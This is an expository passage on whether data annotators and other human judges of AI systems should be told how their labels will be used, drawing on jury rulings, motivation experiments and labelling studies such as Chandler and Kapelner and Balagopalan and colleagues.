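*Ethics of Data Work*, by Yang and eight colleagues, describes an industry in which companies, often in richer countries, outsource data work to people in poorer ones, who earn little, have few social protections and work under close surveillance. Yang's co-authors include Milagros Miceli, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin who has studied data work for years, and Kauffman and Alexis Chávez, both of Turkopticon. They argue that researchers are responsible for the workers they engage, even when they hire them through a platform or an outsourcing company, and should not run a project if they cannot ensure the workers' well-being.

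People who put authority first doubt that a sentence about purpose would change much under these conditions. If Appen had told Ismail that the US military might use his transcriptions, he could have refused, but probably only by giving up income that would have been hard to replace in a refugee camp. He would have better understood what he was agreeing to without being much freer to refuse.

Díaz and colleagues collect evidence of how weak an online worker's position can be. 94% of crowdworkers in a survey published in 2015 had done work that a requester rejected or did not pay for. Some platforms let requesters keep and use the work they reject. Requesters can block workers who send them feedback, and Amazon has reportedly suspended the accounts of Mechanical Turk workers who criticised the company. Moderators of disturbing content often have to sign agreements that prevent them from discussing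 it with anyone, even for support. These findings are several years old and come mainly from crowdsourcing platforms, so they may not apply to a well-paid expert who writes difficult questions for ChatGPT.

Telling vulnerable workers how their labels will be used might even make the labels less honest. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, concludes that workers in insecure jobs often give the answers they think the requester wants, to avoid losing money. A worker who learns that a company wants to prove its chatbot safe also learns which answers will please the company. Supporters of blinding and supporters of authority both expect the labels to shift, but supporters of blinding would hide the purpose, while supporters of authority would stop the company from punishing honest answers.

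The authority view applies beyond annotators. A red-teamer may know exactly how dangerous a fault is but have no power to delay the release. Research on human oversight raises a similar doubt about reviewers who have only seconds to approve what an AI system proposes.

According to the Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021), clients' staff, such as product managers and data scientists, have much of the power to improve working conditions. Their everyday decisions about deadlines, instructions and prices often shape those conditions for workers they never meet. Clients who hire through a managed service may not know whether the workers are employees, subcontractors or people on a crowdsourcing site. A client who doesn't know this cannot be sure that an explanation of the work's purpose will reach the workers.

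The main weakness of this view is that information can itself be a source of power. Turkopticon, which began as a browser add-on, lets Mechanical Turk workers review requesters and warn each other about bad ones. Kauffman needed no new authority to stop labelling border crossings, only a reason to suspect what the work was for. Workers with a guaranteed right to refuse weapons projects cannot use it unless they know which projects involve weapons. Yang and colleagues include transparent communication among their principles, so they are not arguing for secrecy. They object to a company telling workers the purpose of their work, changing nothing else and considering that enough.

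### Two rulings on what juries should know

American courts have faced a similar problem with juries, and two Supreme Court rulings seem at first to point in opposite directions.

The earlier one is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985). Bobby Caldwell shot and killed the owner of a grocery store while robbing it. A jury convicted him of murder and then had to sentence him to death or life imprisonment. His lawyers told the jurors that his life was in their hands. The prosecutor called this unfair, told the jurors "your decision is not the final decision", and explained that the state's supreme court would automatically review it. The trial judge told the jurors that this was proper for them to know. They sentenced Caldwell to death, and the sentence stood because the state's supreme court split evenly on it.

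The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the sentence by five votes to three. It ruled that the Constitution does not allow a death sentence from a jury that the state has led to believe that the responsibility lies elsewhere. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion gives four reasons to fear that such a jury will be unreliable and biased towards death:

- An appeal court cannot take over the jury's job. It never sees the defendant or hears the plea for mercy, and it presumes that the jury was right.
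- Jurors who do not think the defendant should die may still vote for death to "send a message", trusting the appeal court to correct them.
- The appeal court reviews only death sentences. Jurors who want to pass the decision on can do so only by choosing death.
- Deciding whether someone should die is so uncomfortable that jurors may welcome a reason to treat their role as minor, especially if the alternative is a panel of respected judges. Jurors who favour death could also use the appeal to win over reluctant colleagues.

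Together these describe how a death sentence can go through without anyone having decided that the defendant should die, because the jury and the court each rely on the other.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but wrote separately to say that the problem was the false impression the remarks gave. Jurors may already have mistaken ideas about appeals, she wrote, and a state should be free to explain the process accurately, including how limited the review is. Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He thought the Court had exaggerated a few remarks, since the same prosecutor went on to tell jurors that deciding the facts was their job alone. He also called it conjecture that a jury with a weaker sense of responsibility would lean towards death. The majority overturned the sentence because it could not say that the remarks had no effect, though it did not claim to know that they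 had changed the verdict.

Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court case *Shannon v. United States* (1994) concerned a jury that was not told what would follow from its verdict. When police in Tupelo, Mississippi, stopped Terry Lee Shannon, he told an officer that he did not want to live any more, drew a pistol and shot himself in the chest. He survived, and prosecutors charged him with illegally possessing a gun. Shannon argued that he had been insane, and asked the judge to tell the jurors that if they agreed, he would go to a psychiatric hospital rather than walk free. The judge refused and told them to apply the law regardless of the consequences. They found him guilty. According to the Fifth Circuit, the appeal court that upheld the conviction, he received fifteen years without parole because of his earlier convictions.

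The U.S. Supreme Court also upheld it, by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that juries find the facts and judges impose the sentence, so information about consequences is irrelevant to the jury's task. He added that it distracts jurors and may confuse them. Shannon had argued that uninformed jurors might convict an insane man for fear that he would otherwise go free. Thomas answered that the truth might not reassure them, because the law guaranteed only a hearing within 40 days, after which a court could release Shannon. A juror who learned this might vote to convict to prevent his release. Thomas also warned that if jurors had to hear about psychiatric hospitals, they might also have to hear about minimum sentences and parole.

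Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun. Federal courts in Washington, D.C., had given juries this kind of information since 1957, and he thought it had reduced the risk of injustice. He worried that people who are not told about the consequences still think about them and may imagine the wrong ones.

*Shannon*'s rule still applies. The Ninth Circuit's *6.22 Jury Consideration of Punishment*, a model instruction for federal judges in the western United States, tells jurors that the court decides punishment and that they may not consider it. The court revised the instruction in March 2026. *Shannon* allows exceptions. For example, if a witness or prosecutor tells jurors that an insane defendant would "go free", the judge may need to correct the mistake. The comment on the Ninth Circuit's instruction cites a 2025 case in which jurors heard that some witnesses who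 were cooperating with prosecutors had faced the death penalty. In that case the possible punishment was part of the evidence, because it gave the witnesses a motive to say what prosecutors wanted.

Some scholars doubt the rule altogether. *Is Punishment Relevant After All?* (2010) calls it "largely unexamined" and gives the example of a man who will go to prison for life if a jury convicts him of burglary. Many defence lawyers think jurors who knew about the sentence would vote differently, and prosecutors fight hard to keep it from them. Supporters of the rule can accept that prediction, since it is why they don't want jurors to know.

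The two rulings are compatible because the juries had different jobs. Caldwell's jury had to decide whether he should die, and it could not do that properly while believing that someone else would make the decision. Shannon's jury had to establish what he did and whether he was insane at the time, neither of which depends on what happens to him afterwards. The Court noted in *Shannon* that juries in death penalty cases may have sentencing duties, and that this jury had none.

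The rulings also concern different kinds of information, since Caldwell's jurors heard something misleading and Shannon's were not told something true. Neither ruling permits officials to mislead a jury about its role or requires that a jury hear everything about the consequences of its decision.

The distinction between choosing an outcome and finding facts is useful for people who judge AI systems. An executive who decides whether to launch a model is choosing an outcome, as Caldwell's jury was. Colleagues repeat the prosecutor's error if they tell the executive that another team will catch any remaining dangers when that team checks only for spelling mistakes. An annotator who marks whether a post contains an insult is finding a fact, and so is closer to Shannon's jury.

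Many judges of AI fall between the two. An annotator who judges whether an output is too offensive for a chatbot ever to produce is partly finding a fact and partly setting a rule. NVIDIA's annotators supplied evidence about which answer was better, but each also had a veto over whether a pair stayed in the dataset, and the guidelines did not mention that veto.

### Where the views disagree

The rulings show how thoughtful people have divided the work of judging, but they rest on the justices' beliefs about how jurors behave. Whether those beliefs hold for annotators, red-teamers and approval reviewers is largely a matter for evidence. Apart from the moral question of whether people are responsible for uses they did not know about, the three views disagree on five points:

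1. Does knowing the purpose raise effort or accuracy? People who want to inform judges expect that it does. People who put authority first expect a worker who is short of time and money to hurry anyway.
2. Does the intended use change what the right label is? If it does, a blinded judge may carefully answer the wrong question. If an insult is an insult whatever happens to the person who wrote it, the judge can do without the use.
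3. Do people who know the use bend their judgments? The case for blinding depends on this. A small effect might be a fair price for consent, while a large one could ruin the labels.
4. Do people take less care when the consequences are hidden or shared with others? Marshall feared so in *Caldwell*. If he was right, blinding could protect judges from bias and make them careless at the same time.
5. Does knowledge help people who lack time or authority? Red-teamers and approval reviewers often know more than annotators about what is at stake. If they still miss or wave through serious faults, better briefings alone will not solve the problem.

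## Whether knowing the purpose raises effort or accuracy

People who learn that their labels serve a good cause tend to produce more of them, but the evidence that they also produce more accurate ones is weaker and mixed. The evidence comes from crowdworkers, students, fundraisers and volunteers. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared RLHF annotators or expert raters who were told the purpose of their work with others who were not.

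### Tumour cells and "objects of interest"

Chandler and Kapelner (2012) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*. They hired 2,471 people on Mechanical Turk, 1,318 from the United States and 1,153 from India, to mark cells in medical images. They posted the job under an alias, and the workers did not know they were in an experiment. For each image, workers had to click as close as possible to the centre of each of 90 cells, which took about five minutes.

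Before earning anything, workers had to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz. Chandler and Kapelner assigned each worker at random to one of three groups:

- The tumour group heard that researchers had more images than they could label and needed help finding cancerous cells. The narrator said the researchers appreciated their help, and the screen reminded them in eight places that they were looking for tumours.
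- The uninformed group got the same instructions with "objects of interest" in place of "tumor cells", and heard no reason for the work.
- The discard group also looked for "objects of interest", but learned that nobody would keep their labels. They had to acknowledge this in the quiz, and a message after each image repeated it and promised that they would still get their pay.

Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next, and so on down to a minimum of 2 cents. They could stop after any image and collect their money.

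| | Tumour group | Uninformed group | Discard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre (average per worker) | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Knowing the purpose led people to label more images. The share of what Chandler and Kapelner call high-output workers, those who labelled five or more images, was 8.5 percentage points higher in the tumour group than in the uninformed group, a relative increase of about 23%. For every 100 people who entered each group, the tumour group labelled roughly 570 images, the uninformed group 470 and the discard group 430.

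The tumour group also earned the least per hour. Chandler and Kapelner take this as a sign that people will accept lower pay for meaningful work. Part of the gap arises because the pay for each new image fell as people kept going, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

People who were told the purpose of the work did more of it, but they were not measurably more accurate. The main analysis counts every image separately, so people who labelled many images have more weight than they do in the table. In that analysis, the tumour group was only 0.7 points more accurate than the uninformed group, and given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 4. The discard group labelled about as many images as the uninformed group but was 7.2 points less accurate, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

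Workers who know that nobody will keep their labels also know that nobody will check them, and Chandler and Kapelner point out that this removes the incentive to click carefully. This may explain the discard group's carelessness better than a sense of futility does. In a survey at the end, the discard group rated the task's meaningfulness at 3.44 out of 5, close to the uninformed group's 3.54. The tumour group rated it 4.37.

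Some workers who weren't told the purpose also guessed one. One wrote that they had assumed the "objects" were cells, which made the task "kind of interesting". Another advised the employer to use Mechanical Turk for similar work in pathology. If many people guessed correctly, the experiment understates how much difference knowing the purpose makes.

Nobody needed the labels from any of the groups. Chandler and Kapelner had made the images in Photoshop by rearranging the same clusters of cells, so that they could check every click. They measured how people work when they believe in a purpose, and a developer whose purpose is true and equally appealing could expect much the same results. They noted that anyone could download their code and repeat the experiment, but no direct replication seems to have appeared.

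### Purpose, recognition and pay

The tumour group received both appreciation and an explanation, and either could have kept people working. *Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008), on which Chandler and Kapelner modelled their experiment, shows how much recognition alone can motivate people. The researchers paid 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find pairs of the letter "s" on sheets of random letters, starting at 55 cents for the first sheet and dropping by 5 cents for each further sheet.

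Some students wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. These students completed 9.0 sheets on average. Students completed 6.8 when their sheets were unnamed and the experimenter put them on a pile without looking at them, and 6.3 when the experimenter shredded them immediately. The difference between 6.8 and 6.3 was small enough to be due to chance.

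Nobody told these students what the letters were for, and those who did the most work knew only that someone would look at it. An annotator who submits thousands of comparisons and never hears about them again may feel much like the students whose sheets went on the pile, even if the guidelines begin by stating the purpose.

In a second experiment, 40 male students at Harvard built identical Lego figures for a fee that fell with each one. They built 10.6 on average when the finished figures stayed on the desk in front of them, but 7.2 when the experimenter took each one apart while they built the next. Faster builders made more figures when the figures stayed on the desk, but speed and output were only weakly related when the experimenter dismantled them. If annotation works in the same way, developers who make the work feel pointless may lose the most output from their fastest people. Ariely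 and colleagues measured how much people did, not how well they did it, though they checked the surviving letter sheets for cheating and found none.

Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) ran a field experiment to separate the effects of meaning, money and recognition. They told half the workers that the job was important and the other half that it was of no relevance (described in an earlier version, *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!*, 2014). Workers who were told the job was important put in more effort. Money raised effort equally in both groups, but recognition raised it less among those told the job was important. Kosfeld and colleagues suggest that meaning and recognition may motivate people in the same way. If so, thanking annotators could achieve some of what explaining the purpose does. Because every worker heard one message or the other, the experiment cannot show whether calling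 the job important raised effort or calling it irrelevant lowered it.

None of this shows an improvement in quality. The best evidence for one comes from *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (2011), by Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues. Earlier researchers had found that higher pay generally made crowdworkers more willing to accept a task, or faster at it, but did not improve their work. Rogstadius and colleagues proposed that presenting a task as a way to help others might improve it, and their experiment on Mechanical Turk supported this. Chandler and Kapelner's overall result does not support the idea, but their results for American workers fit it a little better. Americans in the tumour group were 3.9 points more accurate than uninformed Americans, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Indian workers showed no gain.

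### Reading about a purpose and meeting a person

Annotators usually learn the purpose, if at all, from a line of text. *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) compared written information with a meeting. It studied 39 paid callers who raised money from a university's alumni, some of it for scholarships. One group spent five minutes reading a letter from a scholarship student about how the money had changed his life, then five minutes asking him questions. Another group read the same letter and discussed it among themselves. A manager told both groups to remember the student when they were calling. The remaining callers worked as usual.

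A month later, the callers who had met the student were spending 261 minutes a week on the phone, up from 108 before the meeting, and raising $503 a week, up from $186. Callers who had only read the letter barely changed, going from 143 minutes to 147 and from $252 to $254. The increases after the meeting were large, but the study included very few people. The groups were not fully random, since callers could meet the student only if they worked a shift when he was free.

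Grant and colleagues then asked students to improve job application letters by Eric, an actor posing as a fellow student. In one version, some participants saw Eric at the door, where he didn't speak or smile, and others never saw him. Some read that he needed a job to stay in college, and others that he wanted extra spending money. Participants who saw him and read about his serious need spent 30.5 minutes on the letters. The other three groups spent between 25.8 and 27.0 minutes, and those who read about the serious need without seeing him spent the least. The researchers did not measure whether the letters improved.

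On this evidence, a written explanation does little by itself, even for a good cause. Grant's 2008 paper *The significance of task significance* reports more encouraging results from three further field experiments. Fundraising callers who learned how much their work mattered outperformed two comparison groups and improved on their own earlier results. The size of the effect depended on how conscientious callers were and how much they cared about helping others. A single message is therefore unlikely to motivate every annotator on a developer's team.

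Most annotation has no single beneficiary like Eric for annotators to meet. A comparison of two chatbot answers may slightly affect millions of users, or none. A developer could still arrange for annotators to talk to a few people who use the product, or show annotators how an earlier batch of labels changed the model's answers. Both would be more vivid than the usual sentence about purpose, but their effect on label quality is unknown.

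### Volunteers who labelled fewer images more accurately

The experiment that comes closest to telling people that their labels will train AI used unpaid volunteers. For their 2019 paper *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, Lyons and Zhang worked with Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help scientists classify images. Volunteers answered six questions about each photograph of Kenyan grazing land, such as whether it showed green grass, trees or animals. Herders had taken the photographs for a project on coping with drought.

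Lyons and Zhang made three versions of the project page, and Zooniverse emailed a link to each version to 1,100 randomly chosen volunteers. All three pages gave the same scientific background, so no volunteer was wholly uninformed. One email added, "Your contributions will help the advancement of crowd science and machine-learning algorithms!" Another said that contributions would save the researchers time and replace the hiring of student research assistants. The pages linked from these two emails carried similar sentences. The third email and its page had no extra message.

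The 197 volunteers behaved almost the opposite way to Chandler and Kapelner's workers. Those who saw an extra message classified fewer images, and the group with no extra message classified more than twice as many as the group that read about replacing research assistants. Those who saw an extra message were also more accurate. They answered every question about an image correctly 49% of the time after the machine-learning message and 45% after the research-assistant message, compared with 35% with no extra message. Only the improvement with the machine-learning message was clearly more than chance. Total time spent did not differ, so those who saw an extra message worked more slowly and carefully.

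One possible reason for the contrast is pay. Mechanical Turk workers earned a few more cents for each further image, and the tumour story gave them an extra reason to continue. Zooniverse volunteers could click through images for fun, and a sentence about what the researchers wanted may have slowed some of them down or put others off. Lyons and Zhang favour a related explanation, that clearer information attracted volunteers who suited the task better. They could not observe the people who opened the email but decided not to take part, so they cannot say how much of the gain came from a different mix of volunteers and how much from greater care.

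### From tumour cells to chatbot answers

A developer who hopes to improve its comparisons by explaining their purpose would be relying on the example of finding cancer, which is an unusually attractive purpose. Hahm and colleagues told their participants that their judgment would "help improve AI systems", which is vaguer and less moving. A dull purpose may have no effect. In the experiment with Eric, seeing him made no difference when he only wanted spending money.

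Some purposes are unwelcome to the people doing the work. Many workers in the Communications Workers of America survey already believed that they were training AI to replace others, and confirming this is unlikely to motivate them. Some Zooniverse volunteers may also have disliked the message about replacing student assistants, which would help to explain why they did so little. But Lyons and Zhang meant the message to stress the value of volunteers' labour, and they did not test whether anyone disliked it. None of the experimenters told paid workers that their labels would serve an army or a surveillance system. Kauffman's decision to stop marking border crossings suggests that some workers would stop if they were told this.

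The tasks also differ. Marking a cell takes a steady hand and some patience, and workers who knew nothing about tumours already marked 90% of the cells within five pixels of the centre. Comparing two long answers offers many more ways to save effort, such as skimming or choosing whichever answer looks better organised. Extra motivation might therefore improve these judgments more than it improved cell marking. But an annotator with a few minutes per task may not have time to be more careful.

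Chandler and Kapelner expect their findings to hold for other short-term jobs but not for long-term employment. An annotator who spends months on one project could get used to an inspiring purpose or come to care about it more. Grant and colleagues still found an effect after a month, but did not follow the callers any longer. Highly paid expert raters might already take care to protect their reputations, or because they find the questions interesting. Nobody seems to have measured whether explaining the purpose to them raises their effort or accuracy.

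The discard group raises a problem for developers who want to be fully open, because developers discard many labels, including the minority votes at NVIDIA. If annotators take less care when they hear this, telling them how their labels are processed could reduce accuracy, even if telling them the purpose does not. The comparison is loose, because Chandler and Kapelner told workers that every label would be discarded. An annotator whose label might be used still has a reason to get it right, and a developer can add that someone checks the work.

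### How a stated purpose changes who stays

Telling raters the purpose can change a set of labels without changing how anyone works, because it affects who does the work. Chandler and Kapelner could measure accuracy only for people who labelled at least one image. They presume that those who left before then would have done much worse. More people left the discard group, so that group's true loss of accuracy may be larger than 7 points.

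The same process could have hidden an improvement in the tumour group, where about 4 more people in every 100 stayed than in the uninformed group. If those extra people placed only 40% of their clicks accurately, they would have lowered the group's average by about 1.4 points. The tumour story could therefore have made everyone else slightly more careful without raising the average, but the extra people could hardly have hidden a large improvement.

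When the task is clicking on cells, it matters little who does it as long as the clicks are accurate, but it matters more who does it when the task is giving preferences. Suppose 100 annotators compare a cautious answer with a blunt one, and 60 prefer the cautious answer. The developer then announces that the model will advise an army. Thirty of those 60 quit, along with 5 of the other 40. The blunt answer now wins by 35 to 30, although nobody has changed their mind. A reward model trained on the remaining annotators' choices would learn the preferences of people willing to do military work.

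Developers can detect such a shift if all the annotators label the same set of items before they hear the purpose. They can then compare the early answers of those who leave and those who stay to see whether the two groups' preferences already differed. To find out whether knowing the purpose also changes how people work, developers could explain it to a random half of the annotators, compare how much each person's accuracy changes in the two halves, and record who leaves each half.

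Anyone who values consent will see the 35 people who left as using their right to refuse, and will not want the developer to stop people from leaving by hiding the purpose. The developer would still have to replace them with people who prefer cautious answers and do not mind the client, and there may not be many.

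## Whether the intended use changes what the right label is

Even if the same annotators stay on a project and work just as hard, knowing the intended use may change which labels they ought to give. In clear cases, supporters of blinding are plausibly right that a comment is an insult whatever happens to the person who wrote it. In doubtful cases, the right label can depend on the consequences of a mistake. Whether something counts as "large" or "harmful" can also depend on the purpose, even when nobody doubts the facts.

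### What a mistake would cost

Suppose an annotator reads the post "You'll be sorry you said that" and thinks there is a 65% chance that the writer is threatening someone. The form offers only "threat" and "not a threat".

Decision theory has a simple rule for such cases. Let p be the probability that the post is a threat, cFP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and cFN the cost of a miss (a false negative). An annotator who answers "threat" risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × cFP. One who answers "not a threat" risks a miss, at an expected cost of p × cFN. Answering "threat" therefore costs less on average when

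p > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

The right-hand side is the threshold: how sure the annotator should be before answering "threat". It depends only on how the two costs compare.

| What happens to posts labelled "threat" | Worse mistake | Threshold | Answer if 65% sure | Answer if 30% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher counts them | Neither | 0.5 | Threat | Not a threat |
| The company bans the writer for life | False alarm, four times as costly | 0.8 | Not a threat | Not a threat |
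| A specialist takes a second look | Miss, four times as costly | 0.2 | Threat | Threat |

The annotator is 65% sure about the post in every row, but should give a different answer if the company will ban the writer. This is not strategic reporting, because the annotator is applying the company's view of how bad each mistake is, not pushing for a private preference. To apply the rule, annotators only need to know which mistake is worse and by roughly how much. A company can usually tell them that, even though nobody can say exactly how bad a missed threat is.

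Supporters of blinding can reasonably reply that the company could ask annotators how likely the post is to be a threat, and apply the threshold itself. An answer of 65% would work for all three uses. This approach works if the form allows such answers and annotators can estimate probabilities reliably, which many people find hard. A company could instead treat the share of annotators who answer "threat" as a rough probability, but only if it knows what threshold each annotator applied.

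Informing annotators can also lead them and the company to guard against the same false alarms twice. Suppose annotators know about the ban and answer "threat" only when they are 80% sure, and the company bans a writer only if four out of five annotators answer "threat". Each precaution is reasonable, but together they will leave many real threats online. A company that tells annotators about a penalty should therefore also tell them whether to allow for it in their answers.

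The threshold deals with uncertainty about facts, but people can disagree about a label even when they know all the facts. Everyone may agree that a dog weighs 20 kilograms and still disagree about whether it is large. A landlord with small flats could sensibly call it large, while a farmer choosing a guard dog could sensibly call it small. Asking annotators for a probability would not help, because there is no unknown fact to estimate. They need to know what the label is for, or what cutoff its user wants.

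### Features and violations

People judge more leniently when they are deciding whether something breaks a rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented rules for four settings:

- A dress code for an office or school barred high skin exposure, clothes with text or images on them, and short shorts or skirts.
- A school meal policy barred meals with a lot of sugar, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
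- A pet code for an apartment building barred dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.
- An online forum barred threats, obscene language, and negative comments about race, religion and other sensitive characteristics.

The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each setting and hired workers on Mechanical Turk to label them. One group gave descriptive labels. They never saw the rule and only answered whether each of the three features was present. If a worker said yes to any of them, the researchers counted a violation. Another group gave normative labels. They read the rule, answered whether the image or comment broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty workers in each group labelled each item, which produced 40,000 judgments per group in each setting.

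The descriptive labels produced more violations in all four settings, although by the logic of the rules the two methods should give the same result. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The difference between the groups was too large to attribute to chance for 37.8% of the meals, compared with 3.5% of the comments. The gap was usually widest for contentious items, where at least a fifth of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest. The groups clearly differed on 63% of the contentious meals.

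Careless clicking could explain part of this. A worker who wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time will produce a false violation for about 14% of harmless items, because a single tick is enough. But for 11 of the 12 features, the workers who had read the rule were also less likely to say the feature was there, so the gap does not come only from combining three answers into one.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that workers gave the person or thing they were judging the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes it, but wrongly saying it breaks the pet code might harm its owner. In the formula's terms, workers may treat false alarms and misses as equally bad when they report a feature, but treat false alarms as worse when they judge a violation. Fleisig and colleagues similarly read the result as a sign that annotators consider consequences they can easily imagine,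 such as a penalty for breaking a dress code.

This explanation is attractive but unproven. The researchers did not measure what bad consequences the workers had in mind. If concern for other people caused the gap, it might have been widest for clothing and comments, where workers judged a person's outfit or words, but it was widest for meals and dogs. That is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the settings also differ in how vague their features are. It is easier to see whether a shirt has writing on it than whether a meal has a lot of sugar.

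Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Asking whether items complied with the rule, instead of whether they violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the violation instead of after it.

### Why background information did not close the gap

The workers who read a rule also learned something about the situation. A skirt might look shorter to someone thinking about an office than to someone thinking about a party. To test whether knowing the situation caused the gap, Balagopalan and colleagues gave a third group the same questions about features along with some background. For instance, these workers learned they were helping to evaluate whether dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces", but did not see the pet code.

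Workers who were given the background still produced labels that differed from the normative ones in every setting. For meals and dogs, the background had no clear effect. For comments, it seems to have widened the gap. The share of comments with a clear difference from the normative labels rose from about 4% to 10% when workers knew the researchers were interested in whether comments were respectful.

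A developer who wants labels for enforcing a rule would therefore do better to ask annotators whether the rule has been broken than to ask about features and add background. Annotators may not work out the right question from a description of the use, or may answer the question on the form anyway. Describing the use may still help. The third group's background described the situation but did not mention that a tenant might have to give up a dog, so the experiment did not test how annotators would respond if they knew the consequences.

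The wrong kind of label also produced worse models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models to detect violations, using either descriptive or normative labels, and tested them on normative labels not used in training. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and reported too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the normative labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to a larger language model raised accuracy by about 2%, while keeping the small model and switching to normative labels raised it by about 5.5%. The results for comments varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures matter less than the comparison.

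These tests treat the normative labels as correct, which makes sense for a developer who wants software to decide as people would when applying the rule. It makes less sense if people are too lenient for the purpose. A school with a pupil who could die from eating nuts would not want anyone to approve a meal when in doubt. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts and then apply the rule, or to reach a judgment and then find the facts that justify it.

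### Personal opinions and written rules

Asking the right question may not be enough if annotators have to guess the criteria. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, describe two good reasons to collect labels on a subject like hate speech. A researcher who wants to know how people's views differ should encourage annotators to give their own opinions. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy should have annotators apply the policy whatever they think of it. The paper calls the first approach descriptive annotation and the second prescriptive, so its "descriptive" labels are personal opinions and not simply reports of a feature.

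To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
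| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators who had only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal opinions, and they tended to disagree about the same posts. They probably filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. The detailed guidelines got people to apply one standard, although high agreement does not show that the standard was good. The experiment suggests that a company can get consistent labels by writing out its criteria in full, whether or not it explains what the labels are for, but it did not test the effect of telling annotators how their labels would be used.

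However, no guidelines cover every case. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a leak that Röttger and colleagues mention, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. When the guidelines don't settle a case, knowing the purpose of the policy can still help.

The intended use also determines how a developer should treat disagreement. Suppose 6 out of 20 annotators call a post hateful. If the annotators were giving their own opinions, the researcher has learned that a sizeable minority finds the post hateful, and a majority vote would hide this. If they were applying a policy, either some of them made a mistake or the policy is unclear, and the company should find out which. Röttger and colleagues complain that many dataset makers never choose between the two aims. The resulting labels reflect neither a range of opinions nor a consistent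 rule, so they are not much good for either use.

Each aim has drawbacks. Guidelines take expertise to write and time to learn, but outsiders can read them and object to them. Measuring a population's opinions takes far more people than most projects hire. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that collected toxicity ratings from 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples.

### Whose standard a chatbot's annotators apply

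Coyne describes three models, in which a chatbot's annotators extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or exercise authority. Each role calls for a different question and different annotators. Coyne also distinguishes evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks.

| Model | Sample question | Suitable annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | People likely to judge as the designers would |
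| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People who know the subject |
| Evidence about opinion | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative sample, or people who know the community well |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random or representative sample of the public |

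The models differ most clearly when the designers disagree with the annotators. Under the extension model, the designers can overrule the annotators, since the aim was to copy the designers' own judgment. Under the evidence model, it would be irrational for the designers to ignore the annotators' reports, though they may have stronger evidence of their own. Under the authority model, the annotators' decision gives the designers a reason to change the system even if the designers still think the decision is wrong. Coyne compares a group with this authority to a small legislature. He does not think a lone annotator has such authority. The annotators must represent the public, and the developer must have agreed to hand them the decision.

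Coyne matches the models to different tasks. A company may decide for itself whether its chatbot should sound excited or neutral, so annotators who judge tone can extend the designers' preferences. Judging whether a medication dose is correct calls for evidence, because it is a matter of fact. Whether it is offensive to repeat a word from a popular song depends on what a community thinks. He recommends authority for deciding whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether a widely used product should refuse to answer is a political choice, and he thinks the public should have a say in it.

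These roles require different amounts of knowledge about use. A pharmacist can check a dose without knowing whether the answer will train a model or test one. Annotators who extend the designers' judgment need to know the designers' current priorities, which at OpenAI differed between training and evaluation. Those who exercise authority need to know the most, because they can't sensibly decide what a chatbot should be unable to produce without knowing who will use it and what their decision will change. Blinding is therefore much more suitable for the pharmacist than for those who exercise authority.

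Vague instructions can leave annotators unsure which role they have. Coyne points out that OpenAI's labelers could take "harmless" to mean harmless by the company's standards, the public's or their own. If labelers interpret the word differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of answers to different questions. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, but he has not tested it. He calls for experiments on how instructions change the way annotators approach their task.

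Developers can also undermine their own aims by choosing the wrong annotators. When OpenAI recruited labelers for InstructGPT, it generally turned down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This makes sense if labelers are meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but not if the project is meant to discover what the public finds offensive, because it would remove the people whose views the researchers most needed to hear. In early work, by contrast, Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

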